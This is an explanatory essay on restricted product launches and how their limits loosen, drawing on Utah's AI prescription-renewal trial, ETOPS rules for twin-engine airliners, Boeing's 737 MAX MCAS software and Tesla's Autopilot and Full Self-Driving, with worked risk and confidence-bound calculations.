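# Launching AI with restricted scope, and how the restrictions loosen

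## What a restricted launch is and why it might be safe

Early in 2026, the US state of Utah began a deliberately narrow trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the software to extend an existing prescription from a licensed provider by 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Under the plan reported by HLTH (2026), a clinician reviews the first 250 renewals, then reviewers check a 10% sample, and eventually only random audits remain.

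In a restricted launch, a developer or regulator deliberately limits how a system is used, to keep risk low while evidence accumulates. Airlines, carmakers, investment firms and AI laboratories have all launched products this way, and the limits have usually loosened later.

### Four dimensions of scope

Scope is what a system may do. It helps to measure it on four dimensions, because a launch can be tight on one and loose on another. Conditions of use are where and under what circumstances the system may run. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of traffic-jam assist, which steers the car and controls its speed only in a jam on a freeway. Users admitted are the people or organisations who get access. An AI laboratory, for example, may give a new model to a few vetted companies before offering it to everyone. Actions allowed are what the system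 may do for those users. Doctronic's software can renew prescriptions but can't write new ones, and Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reports that it covers 191 common drugs, excluding narcotics, stimulants and injectables. Human supervision required is how closely a person has to watch the system or approve its actions. In Doctronic's case, a clinician reviews each of the first 250 renewals.

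The dimensions can change independently. Under Utah's plan, the list of drugs could stay the same while clinicians go from being involved in every case to one in ten. Anyone who looked only at the list would see no change in scope, though the patient's situation would be quite different.

Driving automation has its own terms for supervision and operating conditions. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of engineers, sorts driving features into six levels, from no automation to full automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the person may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, the feature needs no person as long as the car stays within the feature's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather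 and other conditions its makers designed it for. The levels describe features, not whole cars, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out, so one car might offer Level 3 in a traffic jam and Level 2 on the same road once the jam clears. A maker can widen scope by raising the level or enlarging the domain, and a single software update can do both.

### The case for starting small

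The case begins with some arithmetic. Suppose people use a system N times and each use goes wrong with probability p. A supervisor catches a share c of the failures, and a failure that gets through does damage s on average. Then

expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × s

and each kind of limit works mainly on one of the factors. Fewer users mean a smaller N. Easy conditions lower p, mild actions lower s, and supervision raises c. With a thousand uses, a 1% failure rate and a supervisor who catches nine failures in ten, one failure gets through. Take the supervisor away and open the same system to a million uses, and 10,000 get through. Nobody knows p at the start, which is why the bound matters: even if every single use failed, a launch with a small N and a small s could only do so much damage. (The catch rate c is not a constant either. People who have seen a machine work reliably tend to monitor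 it less well, a decline known as automation complacency.)

A small launch also lets the developer find common failures early, after only a handful of bad outcomes. If one use in twenty goes wrong, the probability of at least one failure in 100 uses is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If one use in a thousand goes wrong, that probability is only 9.5%, so a small launch is much less likely to reveal rare faults. Somebody also has to check the results for failures. In Utah, the company has given the state analyses of cases in which its software and the supervising clinicians disagreed. Such disagreements can reveal an error before it reaches a patient.

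A restricted launch is also easiest to reverse at the beginning. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can require changes to the trial if it observes risks, and a change disrupts little because the trial has few patients. Once millions of people have arranged their work or health care around a product, withdrawing it would itself cause harm, and the people who stand to lose will object. Reversing a step therefore probably gets harder each time the restrictions loosen.

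The remaining argument, and the most important, is that real use yields evidence that no test can. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, compares a self-driving car with a curtain air bag. Engineers can define the conditions in which an air bag has to work and recreate them in a laboratory. They can't do that for a car in traffic, because the situations are too diverse and unpredictable, so Kalra and Paddock consider extensive testing on public roads essential. Somebody has to bear some risk to get this evidence, and a restricted launch keeps that risk small.

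*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this reasoning, called "confidence bootstrapping". An operator deploys in stages and ties each stage to a cautious statistical prediction of how likely the system is to run without failure over a limited future period. The first deployment is small, which limits the risk. Safe operation then tightens the prediction, which supports a larger deployment.

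### The objection

Critics can accept all of that and still object to the wider launch that usually follows. They argue that a record gathered inside the limits gives little information about conditions outside them. Developers choose the first conditions because they are easy. The better the limits keep risk low, the fewer difficult situations the record contains, and those are the situations the wider launch will add.

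They also object that people tend to compare a proposed step with the step before it, not with the starting point. Ten steps that each widen scope by 25% end at more than nine times the original scope, though nobody approved a ninefold increase. Doubts also accumulate. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, at each of five steps, that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the previous ones. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five judgements are right is only 59%. Members of the public seem to expect something like this. *‘You Wouldn’t have Your Granny Using Them’* reports on focus groups about civil drones, in which one participant worried that "to start off, it's quite tight, the rules, and then it becomes lax".

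Neither complaint makes a restricted launch worse than a full launch on the first day, which would have the same gaps in its evidence and expose far more people to the resulting risks. The complaints are objections to loosening the restrictions, and to treating a safe start as proof that the later stages will be safe too.

### Planned expansion, drift and function creep

Scope can widen in different ways, and not all of them should be called creep. Sometimes the developer or regulator sets out beforehand how the limits will loosen, as Utah did with its 250 reviewed renewals followed by sampling and audits. The value of such a plan depends on what triggers each stage. An evidence gate is a rule that scope may widen only when the system has met a stated measurement, such as an error rate below some figure. A calendar date is not an evidence gate, nor is a count of completed cases alone, since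 the count rises whether or not the decisions were correct.

In other cases, users change how they use a system without anyone in charge deciding that they should. SAE International defines its levels by the role that the design gives the driver, regardless of what the driver does. A person who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on "still has the role of driver", in the words of the standard. That is sensible for a classification, but it means that the official scope can stay fixed while the real supervision falls to nothing. Such changes are not always careless. *Evaluating the Implementation of a Remote-Monitoring Program for Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*, a study of a service for people with a lung condition, uses "technological scope creep" for new routines that staff took on around the technology. The planners had not predicted these routines or set aside time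 for them, though some may have been good for patients.

The older and better-known term is function creep, which scholars of surveillance and technology law use when a system acquires purposes beyond its original one. In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Under this definition, the change must transform the system rather than just enlarge it, and it must go unnoticed while it happens. Because the change alters what the system is properly for, people can reasonably dispute it and should have had the chance to do so.

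Koops relates creep to several other ideas, including incrementalism (policy made by small adjustments), slippery-slope arguments and ratchet effects, in which a change is easy to make and hard to undo. Ratchet effects bear directly on the claim that a restricted launch is reversible. He also explains that people use a word as loaded as "creep" to claim that a series of changes which looked linear was not, and that at some point a difference of degree became a difference of kind. He proposes a procedural remedy, which Kornweitz summarises in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*. Those responsible should regularly assess how the system functions and, if it has changed, either argue why the change fits what the system is supposed to do or take measures to make it more acceptable.

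Kornweitz thinks this remedy rests on a mistake. In an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that people build algorithmic systems so that they or others can repurpose them, so creep is how such systems normally operate. For example, an employer may install software to control who enters a site and later use it to track attendance, without any technical failure. This seems right about flexible software, and it is a good reason not to rely on the designer's original intention as a safeguard. It is a less persuasive reason to give up on limits, because even if repurposing is to be expected, someone can at least decide in advance who has to justify it and on what grounds.

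Scope creep here means widening a system's scope in steps that are not each justified by evidence about the wider use. Unlike function creep, it can happen without a change of function. A prescription system that keeps its purpose but loses its reviewing clinician has not changed function in Koops's sense, but its scope has crept if no evidence about unreviewed renewals supported the step. Scope creep is also narrower than function creep in one way, because it excludes new functions that were tested first.

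### What a clean record proves

That definition depends on evidence, and the evidence is very often a period in which nothing went wrong. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much such a period shows, called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credited the rule to the statistician Hanley and recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications.

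Let p be the unknown probability that a single trial fails. If the trials are independent, the probability that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)^n. A large p would make a clean record unlikely, so the calculation looks for the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

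p ≈ 3/n

This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval that starts at zero. The true failure rate may well be far lower, but a clean record can't rule out a rate as high as 3/n at that level of confidence.

For n = 100 the bound is 3% (2.95% without the approximation). For n = 10,000 it is 0.03%, or 3 in 10,000. If the system is used a million times a year once it is in general use, 100 clean trials are consistent with up to 30,000 failures a year, and 10,000 clean trials with up to 300. Whether 300 failures are tolerable depends on the consequences of each one, which the formula doesn't measure.

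Showing that a serious harm is rare takes a very large operating record. Kalra and Paddock applied the exact form of the calculation to road deaths. American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If deaths do occur and the aim is to estimate their rate to within 20%, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. A contributor to the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a safety engineers' mailing list, accepted the mileage but questioned the assumption of 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a fair correction, but it shows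 that only a large deployment can produce enough evidence about rare harms, and a restricted launch is small by design. Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, likewise warn that confidence in very low failure rates may require an infeasible amount of failure-free operation.

A related calculation shows how large the next step can be, even when only the number of uses changes. Suppose every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the trials. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 100 clean trials, a system has a 91% chance of getting through the next 10 without a failure, a 50% chance for the next 100, and a 1% chance for the next 10,000. The starting assumption is pessimistic, since engineers usually know something about a product before they release it. *The Role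 of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more generally that an upper 95% bound or a deliberately neutral starting assumption can backfire when people use it in later decisions, and that it is better to use all the available information. But even under a less pessimistic assumption, a clean record is much better evidence for another run of about the same length than for one a hundred times as long.

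This holds only under the conditions listed in O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*: the trials are independent, each has two possible outcomes, and the probability of failure is constant. The first condition is hard to meet with software. Ten thousand runs on nearly identical inputs amount to far fewer than ten thousand independent trials, because a flaw that doesn't appear in one run probably won't appear in the others.

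A wider scope breaks the last condition. Suppose a system has passed 10,000 trials in easy conditions, and its operator now admits hard conditions, which will make up a tenth of all uses. Write p_E for the failure rate in easy conditions and p_H for the rate in hard ones. The new overall rate is

0.9 × p_E + 0.1 × p_H

The record puts an upper bound of 0.03% on p_E but no bound on p_H, because no trial took place in hard conditions. As far as the trials show, p_H could be 100%, which would raise the upper bound on the overall rate from 0.03% to slightly more than 10%. Nobody believes that p_H is that high, but the reason for thinking it is lower has to come from something other than the record.

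Removing a supervisor has the same effect, though this is easier to miss. A record of harms that reached a patient or a passenger measures the software and the supervisor together, so it stops applying when the supervisor leaves. A record of the errors that the supervisor corrected would be much more useful, because it measures the software alone.

A record from old conditions may add only a little evidence about new ones, even when there is some reason to think the two are similar. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult scenarios made up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, so the example assumes an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. It then calculates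 how confident this assessor could be, on the most cautious reading of the evidence, that the car would fail in fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the assessor could be 84.4% confident. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raised this only to 89.9%, and the gain was levelling off. Those 1,000 winter scenarios could replace about 120 summer ones.

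That result is evidence against both accepting a record from narrow use in full and dismissing it as worthless, the common all-or-nothing approach that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticise. But their example favours reusing old evidence, because the car moved from harder conditions to easier ones. A restricted launch normally widens in the other direction, such as from quiet suburbs to freeways or from reviewed decisions to unreviewed ones. An assessor could hardly be 90% confident that those new conditions are no worse, so the old record would replace even fewer new trials. Their example also kept the system itself fixed, whereas developers often change the software and the scope together.

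So a long safe record can't by itself show whether a wider launch was justified. A history of any restricted launch has to cover what the limit was and which of the four dimensions it was on, who widened it and why, and what evidence, if any, was about the wider use rather than the earlier, narrow use.

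## Two aviation precedents: twin-engine airliners over oceans and the 737 MAX flight software

Aviation regulators have spent decades loosening the limit on how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from the nearest usable airport. They did this in stages and attached a published number to most of them. The rules are called ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes. Of the four dimensions of scope, ETOPS restricts the conditions of use, because the airplane and its crew can stay the same while the route moves farther out over the ocean.

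### Why 60 minutes

When one engine of a twin-engine airplane fails, the crew has to reach a runway before the other fails too. This was a serious worry with piston engines. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a legal history of the rules, reports that in 1952 a piston engine failed about once every 4,000 flight hours, and that a double failure happened about once every 8 million. At that rate, a fleet of 200 airplanes, each flying 2,500 hours a year, could expect a double failure every 16 years.

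The American restriction goes back to 1936, when operators had to show that there were landing fields at least every 100 miles along a route. According to US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), the rule changed in 1953 to require airplanes with two or three engines to stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, and a 1964 change exempted those with three. The 60 minutes are flying time in still air at the speed the airplane can sustain on one engine, and the rule covers deserts and ice as well as water.

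By the 1980s jet engines were far more reliable, and new twins such as the Boeing 767 had the range to cross an ocean. Airlines wanted to use them on these routes because they cost less to run than three- or four-engine airplanes. The FAA acknowledges in its documents that the pressure to loosen the rule came from industry. On February 1, 1985, a TWA 767 flew from Boston to Paris on a route that went up to 75 minutes from an airport, with eleven FAA representatives on board to watch the engine readings. According to DeSantis, the more direct route saved 76 nautical miles.

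### The steps and their numbers

In June 1985 the FAA set out how an airline could get permission to fly twin-engine airliners up to 120 minutes from a suitable airport, and in December 1988 it raised the maximum to 180. The FAA relied mainly on the in-flight shutdown rate, which is the number of times an engine failed or was shut down in the air, divided by the total hours run by all engines of that type on that type of airplane, worldwide, over the past 12 months. *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the FAA regulation that made this guidance permanent, lists the requirements at each step.

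| Longest diversion | Introduced | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Experience the airline needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977, in the Caribbean | no figure | no minimum |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | no figure until 1988, then about 0.05 | 12 months with that airplane and engine |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 12 months of 120-minute operations |
| 207 minutes | 2000, North Pacific only | 0.02 | current approval for 180 minutes |

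For 120-minute approval, a manufacturer whose engines were between 0.02 and 0.05 had to show that a list of specific repairs and design changes would bring them down to 0.02. The 120-minute stage therefore gave manufacturers and airlines time to fix known faults, and after a year at that stage the airplane could qualify for 180 minutes.

The FAA did much of the checking itself. Under its *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985), a group of FAA specialists examined the cause of every engine shutdown in the world fleet, normally after the engines had run for at least 250,000 hours. FAA inspectors then reviewed the airline's maintenance, training and dispatching, and watched a validation flight on which the crew dealt with emergencies such as the loss of an engine. After approval, the manufacturer and the FAA kept tracking the world fleet, each airline tracked its own, and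 the FAA could shorten an airline's permitted diversion time or withdraw its permission.

This evidence transferred to the wider use unusually well. The world fleet includes airplanes that fly only over land, but their engines cruise under much the same conditions as engines over the Atlantic. The main change on an ocean route is how long the second engine may have to run alone, and that time can be included directly in the risk calculation. The FAA asked for separate proof where ordinary service provided no evidence. For example, the cargo hold's fire suppression had to last 15 minutes longer than the longest diversion, and the auxiliary power unit had to start after hours in the cold at high altitude.

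The history was less orderly than the table suggests. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal that preceded the 2007 regulation, says that the agency approved airplanes between 1985 and 1989 without a defined standard of engine reliability. Its engineers instead tried to fix every problem they found. The increase from 60 to 120 minutes therefore relied on expert judgement and a theoretical target, and the requirement for evidence came only with the next step. The FAA also loosened the experience requirement by accepting simulations, demonstrations and experience with related engines in place of the 12 months. Its 2008 guidance says that most later approvals used this "accelerated" route.

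A breach of the limit also doesn't lead automatically to a withdrawal. The FAA explained why in 2007 with an example. Ten twins flying ten hours a day run their engines for 73,000 hours a year, so a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine hours, which would keep the airline above a limit of 0.01 for the next year. The agency therefore treats a high rate at an airline as a reason to investigate the cause. This is statistically sensible, but it leaves more to the regulator's discretion than an automatic threshold would.

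An airlines' association asked the FAA to allow 207 minutes, and the FAA agreed only for North Pacific flights on days when weather or airport conditions ruled out a 180-minute route. The 2007 regulation then allowed routes beyond 180 minutes in specified parts of the world, for engines with a rate of 0.01 or less. By December 2011, the FAA had approved Boeing 777s with General Electric engines for diversions of up to five and a half hours, according to AIN's *Boeing To Offer up to 330-Minute ETOPS on 777* (2011).

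### The chance of losing both engines

After one engine shuts down, the chance that the other also stops during the diversion is about r × T, where r is the shutdown rate per engine-hour and T is the length of the diversion in hours. At the 180-minute standard, r is 0.02 per 1,000 hours, or 0.00002, and T is 3, so the chance is 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000.

That is the risk once an engine has failed. An eight-hour flight with two engines is 16 engine-hours, so the chance of a first failure is 16 × 0.00002 = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,100. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a double failure on roughly one flight in 52 million. The true risk should be lower if the failures are unrelated, because the calculation assumes every first failure happens at the point farthest from an airport.

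Per hour of flight, the risk of losing both engines is

2 × r² × T

and this allows a comparison of the stages. With the piston engines of 1952 and a one-hour diversion, it gives one double failure in 8 million hours, the same figure that DeSantis reports. With a rate of 0.05 and two hours, it gives one in 100 million, which is exactly the target that the FAA had set in 1985. With 0.02 and three hours it gives one in 417 million, and with 0.01 and five and a half hours about one in 900 million. On this measure, the risk fell at every one of these steps even though the permitted distance grew, because the formula squares the shutdown rate and not the time.

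The FAA's 2003 proposal relies on the same property. It multiplies a route's "footprint" (its length times the average distance to an airport) by the square of the engine shutdown rate, and treats the result as an index of risk. By this index, an engine that shuts down half as often can serve a route with four times the footprint at no greater risk. The agency still wanted airlines to keep diversions as short as they could, since a longer diversion is riskier with any engine.

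All of this assumes that the two engines fail independently, which is sometimes false. The FAA listed cases in which one cause affected several engines. An Eastern Airlines jet nearly lost all three engines because mechanics had installed the same part wrongly on them. Volcanic ash over Alaska severely damaged all four engines of a 747. An Air Canada 767 and an Air Transat A330 ran out of fuel and had to glide to a landing. A worn engine may also fail because the crew increases its power after the other one stops.

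Even a small share of such cases would cause most double failures. Suppose one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. At the 180-minute standard, this alone would produce a double failure every 25 million hours, about 17 times as often as independent failures would. The FAA called shared causes the biggest remaining threat to long-range flights and addressed them with measures other than the shutdown rate. One is that the same person should not work on both engines before a flight.

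### The Boeing 777: tests in place of service

In 1990 Boeing applied for approval of a new large twin-engine airliner, the 777, and wanted permission for 180-minute diversions from the first day of service. The existing route to that permission required 250,000 engine-hours in service and then a year of flying under a 120-minute limit, so a new airplane could not qualify that way before entering service.

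The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994), its rules for the 777, acknowledged that a period of commercial service had generally been necessary to reveal problems that certification tests missed. But several recent airplanes had entered service with very reliable engines, and the agency thought a sufficiently demanding programme could produce a "mature" airplane at launch. It required Boeing to design the engines to prevent shutdowns, whereas earlier designers had aimed mainly at surviving them. Boeing had to remove the known causes of shutdowns on older airplanes and test those fixes. It also had to run an engine through 3,000 cycles, fly a complete airplane on 1,000 simulated airline flights, and fix every problem that could affect a long diversion. *Boeing's 777 Will Be Tops When It Comes To Etops* (1993), a defence of the plan in The Seattle Times, counted more than 70 new tests for the engines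 and more than 140 for the airplane's systems.

Two of the seven commenters on the FAA's draft opposed allowing 180 minutes without some real service first. One of them proposed starting at 120 minutes and moving to 180 after 20,000 engine-hours if the engine derived from an existing design, or 50,000 if its technology was new. The FAA replied that 99% of the problems that led to shutdowns on the airplanes it had already assessed had appeared within 3,000 cycles, so the tests should reveal virtually all of them.

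European regulators were more cautious. The aviation journalist Guy Norris reported that they would allow no more than 120 minutes at first and wanted 50,000 engine-hours in service before approving the General Electric version for 180. In 1995 the FAA approved 180 minutes for United's 777s with Pratt & Whitney engines, while European regulators planned a limit of 120, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Grants Full ETOPS To Boeing 777, United; JAA Plans 120-Minute Limit*.

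The statistics supported the critics. If each of the 1,000 test flights had lasted five hours, the two engines would have run for a combined 10,000 hours. By the rule of three, even no shutdowns in that time could not have excluded a rate of 0.3 per 1,000 hours, 15 times the limit. No shutdowns in 250,000 hours would have excluded any rate above 0.012. But the 50,000 hours that the critics wanted would have excluded only rates above 0.06, so their proposal would not have shown that the engines met the limit either. The FAA's argument was that engineers knew why engines had failed in the past and could test whether the new ones shared those faults. That argument is reasonable for a machine with many close predecessors, but weaker for new technology.

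Later events mostly support the FAA. In March 2003 a United 777 lost an engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other before landing safely in Hawaii. One good outcome is weak evidence about a rate, but the FAA also found that shutdown rates across the industry had fallen to 0.01 or lower, half of what it had once thought achievable, and it wrote the test-based route into the permanent rules. DeSantis concludes that no ETOPS flight had been lost to a danger that the rules were meant to address. He excludes a British Airways 777 that came down short of the runway at Heathrow in 2008, because it was landing at the time. The exclusion is fair by definition, but ice had restricted the fuel supply to both engines, and the shutdown rate can't measure the risk of a shared cause like this.

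### MCAS: a function that outgrew its assessment

The flight software on Boeing's 737 MAX is a contrasting case. The MAX, which entered service in 2017, has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. When the wing meets the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack), the engine housings generate lift and push the nose up. The pilot's control column then feels lighter as the airplane approaches a stall, which certification rules don't allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal tail to bring the nose down without any command from the pilots.

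Boeing first designed MCAS only for steep turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never make. It acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, test pilots found that the airplane also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, and Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. The tail has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit. It also removed the g-force condition, because a slow stall involves no unusual g-force. According to the statement of facts in Boeing's 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, MCAS could now act at speeds down to about Mach 0.2, a range that includes the minutes after take-off.

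Without the g-force condition, a false reading of the angle of attack could set MCAS off. The airplane has two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. The limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each activation, not to the total. If the pilots corrected the tail with their electric switches and the faulty sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS could act again five seconds later.

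Boeing's hazard assessment did not keep pace. In such an assessment, engineers classify a function's failure by its consequences, and the category determines how rare the failure must be and how closely they must study it. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two categories below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had checked this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but had not simulated a sensor failure that could trigger this movement. Such a failure would also have shaken the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. Some evidence already contradicted the assumption. A committee of the US House of Representatives (2020) reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more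 than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016, it judged the new version no more hazardous than the old one and kept the same hazard category. It did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general (2020) found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded that nobody had adequately reviewed and updated the assumptions behind the system.

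On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators (2019) found that a replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS kept pushing the nose down, and the crew countered it more than 20 times before losing control. The airplane had the same fault the day before, and that crew survived by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. Some pilots could therefore handle the failure, but Boeing's category required practically all pilots to do so.

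The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It reminded airlines of the procedure and let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, MCAS again acted on a false reading from one sensor, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX. Before the FAA let it return to service in November 2020, Boeing had to make MCAS compare both sensors, act only once each time the angle rises, and never move the tail so far that pilots can't counteract it with the control column.

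Boeing widened MCAS during development, and no passenger ever flew with the 0.6-degree version. MCAS was therefore not a restricted launch, and there was no safe record from narrow use for anyone to overvalue. It is an example of outdated evidence, because the assessment described an earlier version than the one that was approved.

Both cases involved a fourfold increase in scope. Under the FAA's model, a twin-engine airliner could fly a route with four times the footprint only if its engines failed half as often, and engineers could check the failure rate against a worldwide count of engine shutdowns. Boeing let MCAS move the 737 MAX's tail four times as far and removed one of the conditions for activating it, but did not require a more reliable sensor and kept the hazard category from the old design.

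## Tesla Autopilot: limits stated in the manual but not enforced by the car

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, combines cruise control that slows for the car in front with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road constantly. Tesla designed Autosteer for limited-access highways, which have no crossings or traffic lights, and when it released the feature in October 2015, it told drivers in the owner's manual to use it there. But the car let them turn it on almost anywhere its camera could find lane markings.

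### From lane-keeping to driverless taxis

Over the next ten years Tesla widened the scope on all four dimensions. In October 2020 it gave a small group of customers a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which follows a route through city streets, makes turns and stops at traffic lights. A year later it began admitting other owners according to a "Safety Score", which it calculated from measures of their driving such as how often they braked hard or followed too closely. Tesla took drivers with perfect scores first, lowered the requirement in steps, and dropped it in November 2022 for anyone in North America who had bought the software.

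The score measured the driver and not FSD, so this was not really an evidence gate. The score was a sensible way to choose the first drivers to supervise FSD, but it meant that the early record came from unusually careful people and was a poor guide to what would happen once everybody else had the software.

In June 2025 Tesla started a taxi service called Robotaxi in Austin, Texas, which runs on a version of the same software. At first a Tesla employee rode in each car as a safety monitor.

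| Product | Began | Where it works | Supervision | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot with Autosteer | October 2015 | meant for limited-access highways, but drivers can use it elsewhere | driver watches constantly | still in older cars; no longer included in new US cars since January 2026 |
| Full Self-Driving | October 2020 for a few owners, November 2022 for all buyers in North America | highways and city streets | driver watches constantly | on sale as "FSD (Supervised)", under federal investigation |
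| Robotaxi | June 2025 | Austin, later other US cities | employee in the car at first; some cars empty of staff from January 2026 | about 1,000 cars |

FSD has always been a Level 2 system, so the driver's official duties have not changed since 2015, but Tesla has made them easier in practice. Early versions checked for a driver by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel, and repeatedly warned the driver when they detected none. From 2024, in cars with a suitable cabin camera, FSD could instead check where the driver was looking, without requiring hands on the wheel.

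### The driver picks the road

Tesla could have made the car enforce the limit in the manual, but it left the choice of road to the driver. A car with satellite positioning and a map can distinguish a freeway from a side street, and in January 2016 Tesla used that ability to keep Autosteer close to the speed limit on residential roads and roads without a central divider. General Motors went further with Super Cruise, launched in 2017, which steers only on highways the company has mapped in advance and uses a camera to check that the driver is looking ahead.

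On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Tesla had not designed Autopilot for highways with cross traffic. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents but can't order product changes, published its findings in 2017. Autopilot had run for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had sensed the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. The NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the car's driver for relying too much on the automation. It also found that Tesla's design had contributed by letting him stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against.

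The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards that limit a Level 2 system to the conditions it was designed for, and that they find a better way to sense whether the driver is engaged. The other five replied, but Tesla had still sent no formal answer in February 2020, when the NTSB finished investigating a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which the driver had been playing a game on his phone.

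Tesla had, however, told NTSB investigators after a 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, that limits on the operational design domain do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where using it is acceptable. In that crash, a Model 3 on Autopilot went under a crossing truck, much as the Model S had three years earlier. The NTSB classified Tesla's response as unacceptable, and in October 2021 its chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, urging the company to act on the recommendations before offering FSD to more people.

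Tesla's position has some support. Under SAE International's standard, the driver of a Level 2 car decides when to turn the system on, and a driver can see roadworks or standing water that a map does not show. But the same standard also assigns Level 2 features a limited design domain, and the driver is badly placed to know what it is. This is because a driver may cover thousands of miles on an unsuitable road without incident before a truck crosses, and each of those miles makes the road seem fine.

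### What investigators found in 956 crashes

A different agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), handles recalls. In August 2021 it opened an investigation after Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier accidents. It upgraded the case in June 2022, under the number EA22002, and closed it in April 2024.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). It excluded 489 because there was too little data, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. The remaining 467 fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path. In 145, the car lost traction, usually on a wet road, and left its lane. In 111, the driver seems to have accidentally cancelled Autosteer by moving the wheel,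 while cruise control kept the car going.

The frontal crashes were the worst, with 14 people killed and 49 injured. For 109 of them, investigators had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the hazard was visible for five seconds or more in 59 cases, and for over ten seconds in 19 of those. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers more than 500 feet in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct the driver's reaction, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

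NHTSA found that these drivers crashed while meeting Tesla's own criteria for an engaged driver; they had not defeated the monitoring. In the harm formula, Tesla was relying on a high catch rate c, but a driver who wasn't supervising the car could still pass Tesla's test for engagement.

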